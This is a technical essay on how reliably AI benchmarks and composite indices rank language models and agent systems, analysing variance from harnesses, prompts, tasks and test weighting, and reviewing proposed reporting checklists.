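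$$E\rho^2_M = \frac{1}{1 + 0.8 + \frac{1}{50} + \frac{3.29}{50}} \approx 0.53$$

With unlimited tasks, the last two terms fall to zero and the reliability is 1/1.8, or 0.56. Using four harnesses with the same 50 tasks cuts the interaction term to 0.2 and raises the reliability to 0.81. If scores are normally distributed, two models picked at random appear in their true order about 76% of the time at a reliability of 0.53, and about 86% of the time at 0.81.

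The reliability also depends on which models are ranked. If the models are closer together, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the first result falls from 0.53 to 0.22, even though the tasks and the harness are the same. A leaderboard that separated the models of two years ago may therefore not separate this year's leading models.

Ranking complete systems moves the differences between harnesses, and the fit between model and harness, from error to signal:

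$$E\rho^2_{MA} = \frac{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_A + \sigma^2_{MA}}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_A + \sigma^2_{MA} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{IM} + \sigma^2_{IA} + \sigma^2_{IMA,e}}{n_i}}$$

Suppose the variance between harnesses is 0.5 and the task-harness variance, which arises because different harnesses suit different tasks, is 1. The same 50 tasks then rank systems with a reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.53 for models.

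### Estimates for nine agent benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances from 29,923 task results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor and colleagues built. The data cover 54 models and 13 harnesses, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Harnesses | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
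|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
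| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

All nine benchmarks rank systems with a reliability of at least 0.935, but their reliability for ranking models ranges from 0.148 on Online Mind2Web to 0.841 on CORE-Bench Hard, even though Online Mind2Web has more than six times as many tasks. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.097, the gain on TAU-bench Airline. Another 300 tasks on Online Mind2Web would barely make its model ranking more reliable.

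Hardy and colleagues also estimated the correlation between the scores that the same models would get on the same tasks in two different harnesses. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. If scores are normally distributed, changing the harness would leave about 55% of pairs of models in the same order on Online Mind2Web and 82% on CORE-Bench Hard, compared with 50% by chance. But the correlation estimates have wide 95% intervals, from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard.

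On both benchmarks, the agreement between harnesses is almost equal to the reliability for models. The formulas give this result when $n_a$ is 1, so the published reliabilities seem to describe a ranking from a single harness. If so, running every model in four harnesses would raise the reliability on Online Mind2Web from 0.15 to only about 0.4.

A harness can also change which tasks agents solve without making them better overall. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that task results depend more on the fit between harness and task than on the fit between model and task. Liu and Han found that changing the harness altered about as many results as rerunning the same set-up, but they compared mature products, whereas many of the leaderboard's harnesses were built for one benchmark. The effects that Hardy and colleagues estimated are also shared by models using the same harness,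 which would be unlikely by chance.

Absolute scores are less reliable than rankings, because a harness that helps every model equally leaves their ranking unchanged but can still move a model past a threshold such as "solves half the tasks". When Hardy and colleagues counted these shared shifts in score as error, reliability was lower on all nine benchmarks and close to zero on several. In their view, these data contain too little signal to support any claim about a model's absolute score.

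### Spreading the same tasks over more benchmarks

If the claim is about agents' work in general, a model's special aptitude for one benchmark also counts as error, and using more benchmarks reduces it. Hardy and colleagues fitted a joint statistical model to all nine benchmarks and obtained these average estimates. The standard deviations are squared here to give variances.

| Source | Variance |
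|---|---|
| Differences between models | 0.61 |
| Models suited to particular benchmarks | 0.27 |
| Models suited to particular harnesses | 0.13 |
| Models suited to particular harnesses on particular benchmarks | 0.30 |

With one harness and enough tasks to make the task terms negligible, a single benchmark has a reliability of 0.61/(0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30), or 0.47. Using nine benchmarks divides the 0.27 and the 0.30 by nine, which raises the reliability to 0.76. Hardy and colleagues' projections for a fixed number of tasks are very close, at about 0.44 when all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 when they are spread over nine. Adding benchmarks does not reduce the 0.13 for harnesses. In this simplified calculation, running every benchmark with a second harness as well would raise the reliability from 0.76 to about 0.85.

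This improvement applies only to the broader claim. A company that wants the best model for software repair gains little from knowing how well models book flights, because it wants to measure their aptitude for repair.

Spreading tasks across benchmarks can also save money. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues project that about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of about 0.71. To check this against the data, they drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random 500 times. The resulting rankings correlated with the full ranking at 0.93 on average, but the same model came first in only 83% of the draws.

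Removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered the joint reliability more than removing any other benchmark, because it separates models well, especially in its own harness. The formula assumes that benchmarks are about equally informative, so adding one on which all the models do equally badly would raise reliability much less than the formula implies.

Hardy and colleagues also compared their estimates of the models' lasting differences with results from four benchmarks outside the analysis. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$, which is based on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order) averaged 0.79 for these estimates and 0.46 for a plain average of the leaderboard's scores. This suggests the adjustment removes some error, but each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and every interval for the improvement included zero.

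### How firm the estimates are

Two or three harnesses per benchmark give only a rough estimate of how much harnesses vary in general. Many combinations of model, harness and benchmark are also missing. Of the 13 harnesses, 11 ran on a single benchmark, and 12 of the 54 models ran in a single harness. The joint analysis relies heavily on the generalist harness because it connects eight of the nine benchmarks.

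On USACO, a set of programming-competition problems, the counts of models and combinations imply that only one of 13 models ran in both harnesses. One model is not enough to tell whether changing the harness reorders models, so the figure of 0.375 must come largely from the statistical model's starting assumptions. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, this dataset has scores in both harnesses for only two of 24 models, although Kapoor and colleagues published such scores for more.

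The theory treats the harnesses as a random sample of acceptable ones, but most benchmarks pair the generalist harness with one built for that benchmark. Such a pair probably differs more than two competing products would. Harness faults also add to the measured variation. When o3's software-repair score drops to zero in the generalist harness, this counts as a large model-harness interaction whether the cause is a poor fit or a bug. If it is a bug, fixing it would raise the reliability of the ranking without any change to the models or tasks.

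Hardy and colleagues also assume that the effects are independent and normally distributed on the log-odds scale. They tried five estimation methods, which sometimes gave very different results. A method without the normality assumption attributed 40% to 57% of the variation to models being better at particular tasks, compared with 1% to 11% in the main analysis. Part of the difference is because that method has no separate category for unexplained variation. Hardy and colleagues say that when the methods disagree about which sources matter most, the benchmark has too little data to settle the question.

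Some of the conclusions are more certain. Removing any one model hardly changed the variance shares. The formulas also count the fit between model and harness as signal for systems and as error for models, so systems were likely from the start to have higher reliability than models. The size of that difference on each benchmark depends on the data and is less certain.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks by 17 models in six harnesses. The model-harness interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If these effects are independent, two equally good models would typically differ by about 5 points in any one harness ($3.5 \times \sqrt{2}$), however many tasks they attempted. The leaderboard's margins of error, which cover only reruns of the same tasks, separate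 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### Why another study finds rankings stable

Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* seems at first to contradict these results. It reports that rankings stay stable when the harness changes, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 across five tests. The data come from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven of the benchmarks Hardy and colleagues used.

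Ndzomga tested whether a shorter test could replace the full one. The method keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly everyone passes or fails do little to separate agents. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks on the benchmarks where it works. To test the method under a change of harness, Ndzomga chose the tasks using agents from all the harnesses but one, then ranked the agents in the remaining harness on both the short test and the full benchmark. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, and 90% of pairs of agents were in the same order.

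Both rankings contain the same systems, each in its own harness. If model A leads B only because the harness suits A, A will probably lead on both the short test and the full one. The zero for o3 is an extreme case, because it would be zero on any selection of those tasks. The short test would therefore reproduce o3's place perfectly, and comparing the two rankings would not show how well o3 did in SWE-Agent.

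The high correlations therefore correspond to the high reliabilities for systems and are compatible with the low ones for models. They also somewhat overstate how well the short test reproduces the full ranking. The short test's tasks are part of the full benchmark, so a lucky success counts in both rankings. The range of 0.90 to 0.96 also uses the best selection method for each benchmark, whereas the correlations averaged over all the methods run from 0.85 to 0.91.

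Ndzomga's results agree with Hardy and colleagues' warning about scores. Predicting each agent's full score from the short test explained 90% of the variation when the test agents came from familiar harnesses, but 65% when they came from a new one. People who run leaderboards of systems can save money with the shorter test, as long as they publish the order rather than the raw scores.

### How much harnesses matter in the same data

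*Just a Wrapper?*, an online post by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, uses the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to compare the importance of models and harnesses. The benchmark and the cost of the run together explained about 52% of the variation in results. Adding the harness as a predictor improved the prediction more than adding the model.

This result concerns performance at a given price and does not show that harnesses matter more than models in general. Most harnesses ran on a single benchmark, so each harness's estimated effect could fit that benchmark, while each model's effect had to be the same on every benchmark. Adjusting for cost also removes part of the difference between models, because stronger models often cost more to run. At a given price, though, harnesses can make a very large difference. In some cases a specialised harness matched the generalist one's accuracy at about a hundredth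 of the cost.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which tested models on tasks from many benchmarks, found the opposite. The estimated effects of eight models covered a range 5.2 times as wide as those of four harnesses. That analysis did not adjust for cost, and having more models than harnesses favours the models, because a range tends to grow with the number of things compared. Neither analysis included an interaction between model and harness, so neither can show whether changing the harness reorders the models.

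Studies that directly compare the variance across harnesses with the variance across models have a related problem. Wang and colleagues show algebraically, in their work on medical agents, that the interaction between model and harness enters both variances. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with three close models, this interaction accounted for about three quarters of the average variance across models, so most of the small differences between those models in any one harness were specific to that harness.

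Gundlach and colleagues also compared model rankings across harnesses. On GAIA, 58% of model pairs kept their order when the harness changed, close to the 61% implied by Hardy and colleagues' average estimate for GAIA (0.33). The specialised harness helped some models on GAIA and hurt others. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialised harness made models more accurate and cheaper to run fairly uniformly, as a general improvement would. Rankings on SciCode were largely the same across harnesses, and SciCode also has one of the highest reliabilities in Hardy and colleagues' analysis.

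The two studies seem to disagree about CORE-Bench Hard. Hardy and colleagues found that it had the highest agreement between harnesses, but Gundlach and colleagues found a negative correlation between its rankings in CORE-Agent and Claude Code. This is probably because the Claude Code results are for Claude models. The differences among a few related models are small, so their order depends more on how well each one fits the harness. The high overall agreement may be a reliable guide when comparing a strong model with a weak one, but a poor guide when comparing two Claude models of similar rank. Because both studies use the same leaderboard, the findings they share do not independently confirm each other.

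### Prompts in place of harnesses

The same formula works for fixed-input benchmarks, with the prompt in place of the harness. A prompt that suits some models better than others adds error that more questions cannot remove.

Gringras's variance shares for ordinary benchmark questions allow a rough comparison with the agent results. Models account for 1.5% of the variance and the model-harness interaction for 0.5%, so with the benchmarks held fixed and unlimited questions, one set-up would have a reliability of about 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5), or 0.75. Only CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode exceed that in the agent analysis, though Gringras tested only six models, and the harnesses did much less than agent harnesses do.

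The most detailed figures on prompt effects concern MMLU. Messing gave three models 200 of its questions in four versions of the prompt and estimated what made the average score uncertain. Differences in difficulty between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty, and models finding different questions hard for another 10.5%. All prompt effects together accounted for 2.7%, and average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off. Counting those as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. A fault in the set-up can therefore account for most of the uncertainty in a fixed-input test too, and the estimate depends on whether the researcher counts such a prompt as acceptable.

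*Brittlebench* (2026) seems to conflict with the low figure for MMLU. According to Messing, it found that changes to the input that preserve its meaning explain nearly half of the variation in performance. That share is an upper limit, because it can include variation between identical runs. It also measures variation in answers to the same question, and some answers can change from wrong to right while others change from right to wrong, with little effect on a model's total or its rank.

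In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) calculated a range of plausible ranks for each of 15 models on MMLU, using 100 prompts and 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects. The ranges were narrow and the models clearly separated when they treated the prompts as a sample from a larger population, but the ranges widened when they treated the subjects as the sample instead, and three models could each have ranked fourth. The difference remained when they used only 57 prompts, to match the number of subjects.

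On MMLU, the choice of subjects adds more uncertainty to the ranking than the choice of prompts does. But the narrow ranges for prompts come from averaging over many of them, and most published scores use only one. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the uncertainty from prompts to about a tenth of what it would be with one, so these results do not show that one prompt is enough.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three versions of each prompt. A model's overall score typically varied by 0.034 between versions, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Models in the middle of the ranking often changed places, while the top and bottom groups stayed apart.

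None of these prompt studies reports how reliable a model ranking from one prompt is, which would be the figure comparable to Hardy and colleagues' estimates. Neuhof and Benjamini's data would be well suited to calculating it, since every model answered the same questions with all 100 prompts. No equivalent dataset exists yet for agents. Building one would mean running a varied group of models in perhaps ten maintained harnesses on the same tasks, with enough repeats to distinguish a poor fit between model and harness from chance.

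## Composite indices: when a general ranking is justified

A *composite index* is a single number per model, calculated from many benchmarks. Anyone who ranks models by it claims that some are better overall than others. An index supports that claim better than a single test does, because a model's special aptitude for one benchmark partly averages out, as it did when Hardy and colleagues pooled nine agent benchmarks. But the ranking also depends on which tests the index includes and how it combines them.

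### A weighted average of nine tests

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The company runs every model itself on nine benchmarks, converts each result to a scale from 0 to 100 and takes a weighted average.

| Category (25% each) | Benchmarks and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long office projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, business workflows (5%); GDP.pdf, questions about long documents (5%) |
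| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to real software projects (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line work (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, research workflows (15%); CritPt v2, hard physics problems (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience, factual questions (10% for accuracy, 5% for not inventing answers); HLE-Diamond, expert questions (10%) |

Most of these results are already percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, like those in chess, based largely on comparisons of two models' work on the same task. Artificial Analysis converts this rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest rating on this test, 1,812, which becomes 65.6 out of 100 and adds 9.8 points to its index score.

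How much each test counts depends on how its scores are scaled and which problems it includes, as well as on its published weight. A lead of 100 Elo points is worth 0.75 points in the index, but it would be worth 1.5 if the company divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000. For CritPt, the company dropped the 30 of 70 problems that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. The seven models all scored the same on those problems, so dropping them multiplies the gaps between the models by 70/40, or 1.75, at the same official weight.

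### How a change of weights reverses two models

Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 5 with 58 points, and GPT-6 Astra is second with 57. Opus scores higher on FrontierCode (46% to 42%), while Astra scores higher on Terminal-Bench-Science (63% to 59%). An index of only these two tests could put either model first, depending on how it weighted them.

| Weight on FrontierCode | Weight on Terminal-Bench-Science | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
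|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 51.2 | 50.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 40% | 60% | 53.8 | 54.6 |

In general, suppose model A leads by $a$ points on one test and trails by $b$ on another. If the first test has weight $w$ and the second has the rest, A's overall lead is

$$wa - (1-w)b$$

which falls to zero when $w = b/(a+b)$. Here $a$ and $b$ are both 4, so the lead changes hands at equal weights. A software company and a research laboratory could therefore accept every score and still disagree about which model is better.

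The full index is less sensitive to weighting than this example. The two tests have equal weight in it and their score differences cancel out, so Opus's lead comes from the other seven tests. To remove a one-point lead by shifting weight between these two tests alone, the company would have to move 12.5 percentage points from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science. But the published scores are rounded, so the lead could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost two points.

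Changing the tests has already altered the order of two models. Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of its index on 4 September 2026, with Claude Fable 5.1 first and Astra second. Later that month, version 4.3 replaced two tests that made up 15% of the weight, and Artificial Analysis reported that the two models tied at 53. Astra's seven-point lead on the new Terminal-Bench counted for 0.7 points in the index. In version 5, Astra was second and Fable was no longer in the top three.

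The company had good reasons for these changes. It wanted harder tasks, and private ones that developers could not train their models on. But the version of the index is also a test condition. The leader was 3 points ahead of the best open-weight model in version 4.3 and 12 points ahead in version 5. (Anyone can download an open-weight model, though this one's weights had not yet been released.) Artificial Analysis wrote that open-weight models "fall further behind in v5". A headline without "in v5" would lead readers to think that the models had changed rather than the tests.

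### Estimating capability and difficulty together

A weighted average works best when every model takes every test. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Gringras and Salahshoor used to measure how far published studies lag behind the best models, can compare models that took different tests. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation for the score it expects from model $m$ on benchmark $b$:

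$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, which is its index score, and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ controls how quickly the expected score rises with capability. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As capability increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

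Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through a third model that shares a test with each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. On the easier one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 73%, which puts B 10 points above A. On the harder one, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%, which puts C 10 points above B. C is therefore 20 points above A.

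Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to the observed scores. This produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch publishes the average with a 90% interval. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) introduced the method using 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

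The choice of benchmarks affects how much each ability counts in this index, even though nobody sets the weights by hand. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would essentially double its weight without adding any information. They also think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so a model unusually good at those would tend to rank higher than in a more balanced collection.

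### The case for a general ranking

Ho and colleagues found that one number per model predicted benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained an average of 81% of the variation. No single number could predict scores in both programming and physics if the two skills were unrelated.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the same pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The first such sum captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. Models that do well on one test therefore tend to do well on the others, as a general ranking requires.

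The next component was much smaller and barely distinguishable from noise. It was high for models that did well on agent tasks but badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch called it "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in individual benchmark scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

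The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, author of a new book on benchmarks, offers another defence of rankings. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them broken but fixable. He and his colleagues argue that rankings carry over to new tests better than scores do, since a harder test can lower every score without changing the order. Ndzomga's study of shortened agent benchmarks fits this view, because the order of the agents held up under a new harness better than predictions of their exact scores did.

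Rankings can still differ between tests if developers have prepared their models more for some kinds of question than others. Hardt and colleagues therefore propose *train-before-test*, in which every model receives the same training for a benchmark before taking it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that their work showed that rankings often vary substantially between related tasks and that equal preparation brings the rankings closer together.

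That follow-up study achieved a similar effect without a separate set of training questions, by using reinforcement learning at test time. Two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked unprepared models differently, but the rankings agreed much more after the models had equal preparation. The researchers also checked the method on questions they had held back, in case the models had merely adapted to the test.

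This suggests that benchmarks disagree partly because models have had unequal training for them, and that equal training reveals a more general ranking. But two mathematics tests can support only a general ranking in mathematics. Training the models first also changes what the evaluator is comparing. A company that plans to train a model for its own work may care most about how models rank after equal training, while someone who will use a model as sold needs the ranking without it. Outsiders often can't train the leading commercial models, so they can't apply the method to them.

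### What the shared dimension may be measuring

Epoch describes two explanations for the shared dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Either world would produce similar benchmark data. Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

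In the deep world, a high index score is a good reason to expect a model to do well even on a task that no benchmark covers. In the contingent world, how well the model does on such a task depends on whether its developer prepared it for that kind of work.

Model size could also produce a shared dimension. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed OpenLLM Leaderboard results and found that the dominant factor in an ordinary statistical analysis seemed to be a proxy for size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities. This model fitted the data better on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on new tasks more accurately than an earlier method, which condenses each language model's benchmark scores into a few numbers and predicts performance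 from those instead of from size.

This objection counts more against the idea of one general ability than against a general ranking. If larger models are better at most things, ranking them above smaller ones is correct, whatever the reason. The ranking is less useful for comparing two models of similar size, because differences in size produced most of the agreement between tests.

The same problem arises when an analysis combines old and new models. Newer models tend to beat older ones on most tests, which would create a strong shared dimension even if this year's leading models had quite different strengths. Similarly, shoe size and reading skill are correlated among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase with age, but shoe size is little help in predicting which of two ten-year-olds reads better.

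The data and the choice of tests may also strengthen the shared dimension. Before the component analysis, Epoch filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which probably makes the results look more consistent than they are. Some tests also overlap, such as the two levels of FrontierMath, where a model that does well on one is likely to do well on the other. An analysis limited to models released within a few months of one another, with no missing scores, would show how much of the shared dimension remains.

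### More variety, less stability

Adding tests of very different skills is a simple way to broaden an index, but it can make the ranking less stable. Zhang and Hardt described this trade-off in 2024 for benchmarks that combine several tasks. The more the model rankings differ between tasks, the more easily a small change to the tasks alters the combined ranking.

In the formula for two tests, if A leads on both, it leads overall at any weight. The ranking is then stable, but the second test adds little information about the order. If A leads on one test and trails on the other, the second test adds important information, but the ranking depends on the weights.

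Pooling benchmarks can make a ranking more reliable, but only once people agree on how much each skill should count. An index may be very stable only because its tests measure nearly the same thing, so its publisher should also report how often the tests agree.

### The conditions behind each score

An index combines scores that each depend on a particular harness, budget and grader. Ho and colleagues used results from Epoch's own tests, which follow a consistent set-up, and results from elsewhere, which generally use different harnesses for different models on the same benchmark. A model's position in the index may therefore depend partly on who built its harness.

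Artificial Analysis avoids much of this by running the tests itself, so its index compares models in shared harnesses. But 40% of the weight comes from three tests in Stirrup, the company's own harness, and another 25% from two tests in mini-SWE-agent. If a model worked poorly with Stirrup, its scores would suffer on all three tests, so the effect would not average out. If this lowered one model's score by five points relative to another's on each test, the gap in the index would change by two points, more than enough to reverse the top two.

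Budgets make a larger difference. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum reasoning effort, at $10.04 per task, and 35 at low effort, at $0.98. The lower score is one point below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 at maximum effort, at $1.27 per task. Opus leads Sol by three points when cost doesn't matter, but a buyer who can spend only $1.27 per task would get 20 points more from Sol at maximum effort than from Opus at low effort.

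An index also inherits mistakes in its tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) had physicists check answers marked wrong on several physics benchmarks. In most of the cases they checked, they found that the problem was with the question, the reference answer or the grading. After corrections and the removal of some faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. That exam and CritPt, which Sous also audited, together made up 20% of version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index. Version 5 uses a cleaned edition of the exam and a revised CritPt.

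Errors in a benchmark's answer key invalidate a claim like "models still struggle with physics", but they change the ranking only if they affect some models' scores more than others'. That could happen if one model often gives the correct answer and is marked wrong, while another gives the wrong answer listed in the key.

### Distant models and close neighbours

Epoch's equation can be used to estimate how often the model with the higher index score also scores higher on a single test. This requires an estimate of how much actual scores differ from predicted ones. Epoch initially assumes about 10 percentage points for a score near 50%, then revises this for each benchmark to fit the data. The table is only an illustration because it uses the initial figure and treats the two models' deviations as independent.

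| Index scores | Expected lead on WeirdML | Chance of leading on WeirdML | Expected lead on ARC-AGI | Chance of leading on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 146 and 145 | 2 points | 56% | 5 points | 64% |
| 150 and 130 | 37 points | over 99% | 69 points | over 99% |

GPT-5 scores 150 on the index and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. With a gap that large, the index predicts the models' order on both tests well, so it is fairly safe to call GPT-5 the better model in general. When two models are only one point apart, the index predicts their order on WeirdML only slightly better than chance.

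Experiments that change the questions in a benchmark also find that close models swap places while the overall order holds. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for questions on which no family of models did unexpectedly well or badly, then ranked other developers' models using only those questions. On five benchmarks, the new rankings had correlations of 0.900 to 0.948 with the originals, which means that about 95% to 97% of pairs of models kept their order, ignoring ties. Zheng and Yang recommend that anyone reporting a lead of less than one point show that it survives a change of questions.

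*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by drawing 100 simulated tests of 1,000 questions under four sampling rules. Changing the mix of questions could reverse the order of two models, and even change which model a user would select, while leaving the overall ranking much the same.

Specialised models can move much further. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe responses, and a model adapted for finance moved across nine places depending on the benchmark and scoring method. The three models whose ranks varied most had all received extra training in a particular field, and the ranking was least stable in the middle. An index could therefore identify the safest and least safe models fairly well but be a poor guide for choosing between two in the middle.

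A large overall lead also does not guarantee a lead on a particular task. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Opus 5.5 by 12 points in the Artificial Analysis index, yet it has the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%. That test has only 66 tasks, so the lead may be partly luck, but a company that needs a model for command-line work would be wrong to rule Kimi out because of its index score. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its field. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

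Someone with a particular use in mind can also choose the weights to suit it. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) learns how much each test question should count in order to reproduce a ranking that reflects what users want, such as one based on human judgements. Weights learned from small and medium-sized models also worked for ranking much larger ones. The resulting ranking is for a stated purpose, and it can be no better than the preferences used to learn the weights.

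When one model leads on every test, any weighted average ranks it first, so a general ranking doesn't depend on agreement about weights. Opus 5.5 leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 18 points on FrontierCode, 46 on Terminal-Bench-Science and 26 in the overall index. If it also leads on the other seven tests, Opus is the better model on everything the index covers, at maximum effort and in the harnesses used. With Opus at low effort and DeepSeek still at maximum, the index lead falls to 3 points.

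## Reporting practices and the evidence for them

Anyone who repeats Claude Opus 5.5's 26-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the Artificial Analysis index should also give the effort setting. Researchers, conferences and standards bodies have proposed many ways to keep a score together with its conditions. Some let careful readers check a claim, while others reword the claim or change the test so that it supports a broader one. Letting readers check is often not enough. OpenAI published a footnote about its ARC-AGI-3 harness, but a news outlet still reported the 99.9% score without it.

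### Disclosing the conditions

Gringras and Salahshoor found that about half of the abstracts they audited drew conclusions about AI as a class. They have drafted a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, for studies that test an existing language model on an applied task.

| Part of the checklist | What authors report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version; provider and means of access; dates of the evaluation |
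| Comparison | The model's tier within its family, and why they chose it; the declared frame; any human or other comparator |
| Configuration | Whether reasoning was on; reasoning effort; tools and search; harness; prompting strategy |
| Analysis | Sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusion matches the evidence |

Under one proposal, journals would reject any paper that lacks one of three core items: the exact model version, the declared frame and, for models with such a setting, whether reasoning was on. The frame is a statement of what the tested model represents, such as the frontier of AI or a product already in use. For example, an author might write, "We tested GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off. Our results concern low-cost models of this kind and may not apply to the most capable systems." The core items add only about 500 characters to a paper, and they address the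 last stage of widening, where "AI" replaces the model's name.

These items would not be enough for an agent evaluation, because the harness and the tools are among the other ten items and no item covers a limit on steps or total tokens. The rule for rejecting papers is also unsettled. A separate specification of the same checklist makes the model version and the evaluation date the grounds for rejection, and Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two specifications.

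For agents, Zhang and colleagues propose a Harness Card, a form covering seven groups of settings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions. The card for the full harness in their experiment lists a limit of 50 steps of up to 120 seconds each, a context limit of 32,000 tokens and three attempts at a failed tool call. Their minimal harness had the same step limits but a context limit of 200,000 tokens. A reader with both cards could at least see which settings might explain a gap between the scores.

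Such a card would have revealed some of the problems that experimenters later found in the logs. The PI harness's lack of a default time limit on commands belongs under execution, and the OpenHands rule that ends a run after repeated failures belongs under scheduling. Both hurt Kimi K3. But the card has no entry for what happens when a response reaches its length limit, which probably lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score in OpenCode, or for the amount of memory, which moved a Claude model's score by 6 points in Anthropic's test. A longer card could include these, but nobody can list in advance every setting that will matter. Commercial developers may also be unwilling to publish the details of a harness that gives them an advantage.

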